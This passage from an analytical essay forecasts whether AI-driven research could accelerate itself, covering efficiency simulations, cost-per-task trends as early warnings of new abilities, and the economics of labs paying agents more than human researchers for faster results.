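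Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration lasts, more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration lasted in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Efficiency in this model is closely related to the cost of completing a fixed task, but Tadepalli measures it in compute instead of dollars, so dollar prices are useful for this forecast only after an analyst removes the effects of profit margins and cheaper chips. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if experiments are the main bottleneck.

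Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point of improvement on ECI raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current figure at about 9%, based on speedups that AI engineers report, and think it has been rising. The calculation is very rough, and engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. To improve it, Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running agents. Unlike cost per task, those shares would also show which input limits a lab.

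Training data is another possible bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow such an acceleration but probably wouldn't stop it.

### Cost as an early warning

If falling costs came before jumps in ability, forecasters could watch prices for warning signs. The record is mixed.

| Later result | What cost data had shown earlier |
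|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 solves 88% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $0.67 each, mid-2026 | o3 had solved about as many in December 2024, for thousands of dollars each |
| Claude rewrites Bun for $165,000, May 2026 | Claude had written a limited C compiler for $20,000 a few months before |
| GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% for about $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra takes over AISI's hardest test network, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded |

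In the first two cases, an expensive or incomplete success came before a cheaper or more useful one. In the last two, the earlier model failed almost completely, so there was no meaningful price to track. Forecasters couldn't have used falling prices on older benchmarks to tell which new tasks were about to become possible.

A sudden new ability can also distort a smooth price curve. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tracked the cost of running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with the cheapest model that reached each of several scores. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold a year, but excluding one score reduced it to 27-fold. The series for that score included OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which was very expensive and used many tokens.

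The steep fall in cost after o1 mostly reflects how expensive its new ability was at first. It makes more sense to treat a new ability as the start of a new series than to extend that line or drop o1 as an outlier. Extending the line would predict impossibly low prices soon, and dropping o1 would remove the most important event in the data.

Tests with large budgets should give better warnings than price trends. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that AI can do today for the same cost as a person will cost 3% as much in 1.5 to 2.2 years. A tester who lets agents spend as much as a person would cost can see some of what will be cheap by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks in March 2026 was somewhere between a month and several years, if the budget for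 tokens and experiments matched human cost.

METR's published horizon for Opus 4.6 at the time was about 12 hours. Much of the gap between that figure and Greenblatt's estimate probably comes from his choice of easier tasks, which had good automatic checks that let an agent keep fixing its mistakes. He also thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much lower. But two months before Sumner tried the Bun rewrite, Greenblatt's estimate suggested that such projects were feasible.

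### Paying more than a person would cost

A lab may start using agents before they are cheaper than people if the agents are faster. Suppose an improvement would cut a $40 billion annual computing bill by 1%, or about $1.1 million a day. A researcher would find it in ten working days for $12,000 in wages, and a team of agents would find it in two for $120,000. The agents cost ten times as much, but the lab gets the improvement eight days sooner and saves nearly $9 million.

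If a lab is willing to pay $q$ times the human cost, the affordability delay becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln (r/q)}{\ln g}$$

If AI costs ten times as much as a person when it can first do a task, a lab willing to pay that much can use it immediately. An ordinary company that wants AI to cost half as much as a person would wait 1.3 to 1.9 years for the cost to fall. High initial costs would therefore delay the automation of AI research at leading labs less than the automation of most other work.

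Paying for speed helps only when agents can speed up the slow part of the job. If an improvement needs a training run that takes eight days on all the available chips, agents have to wait for it just as a researcher would.
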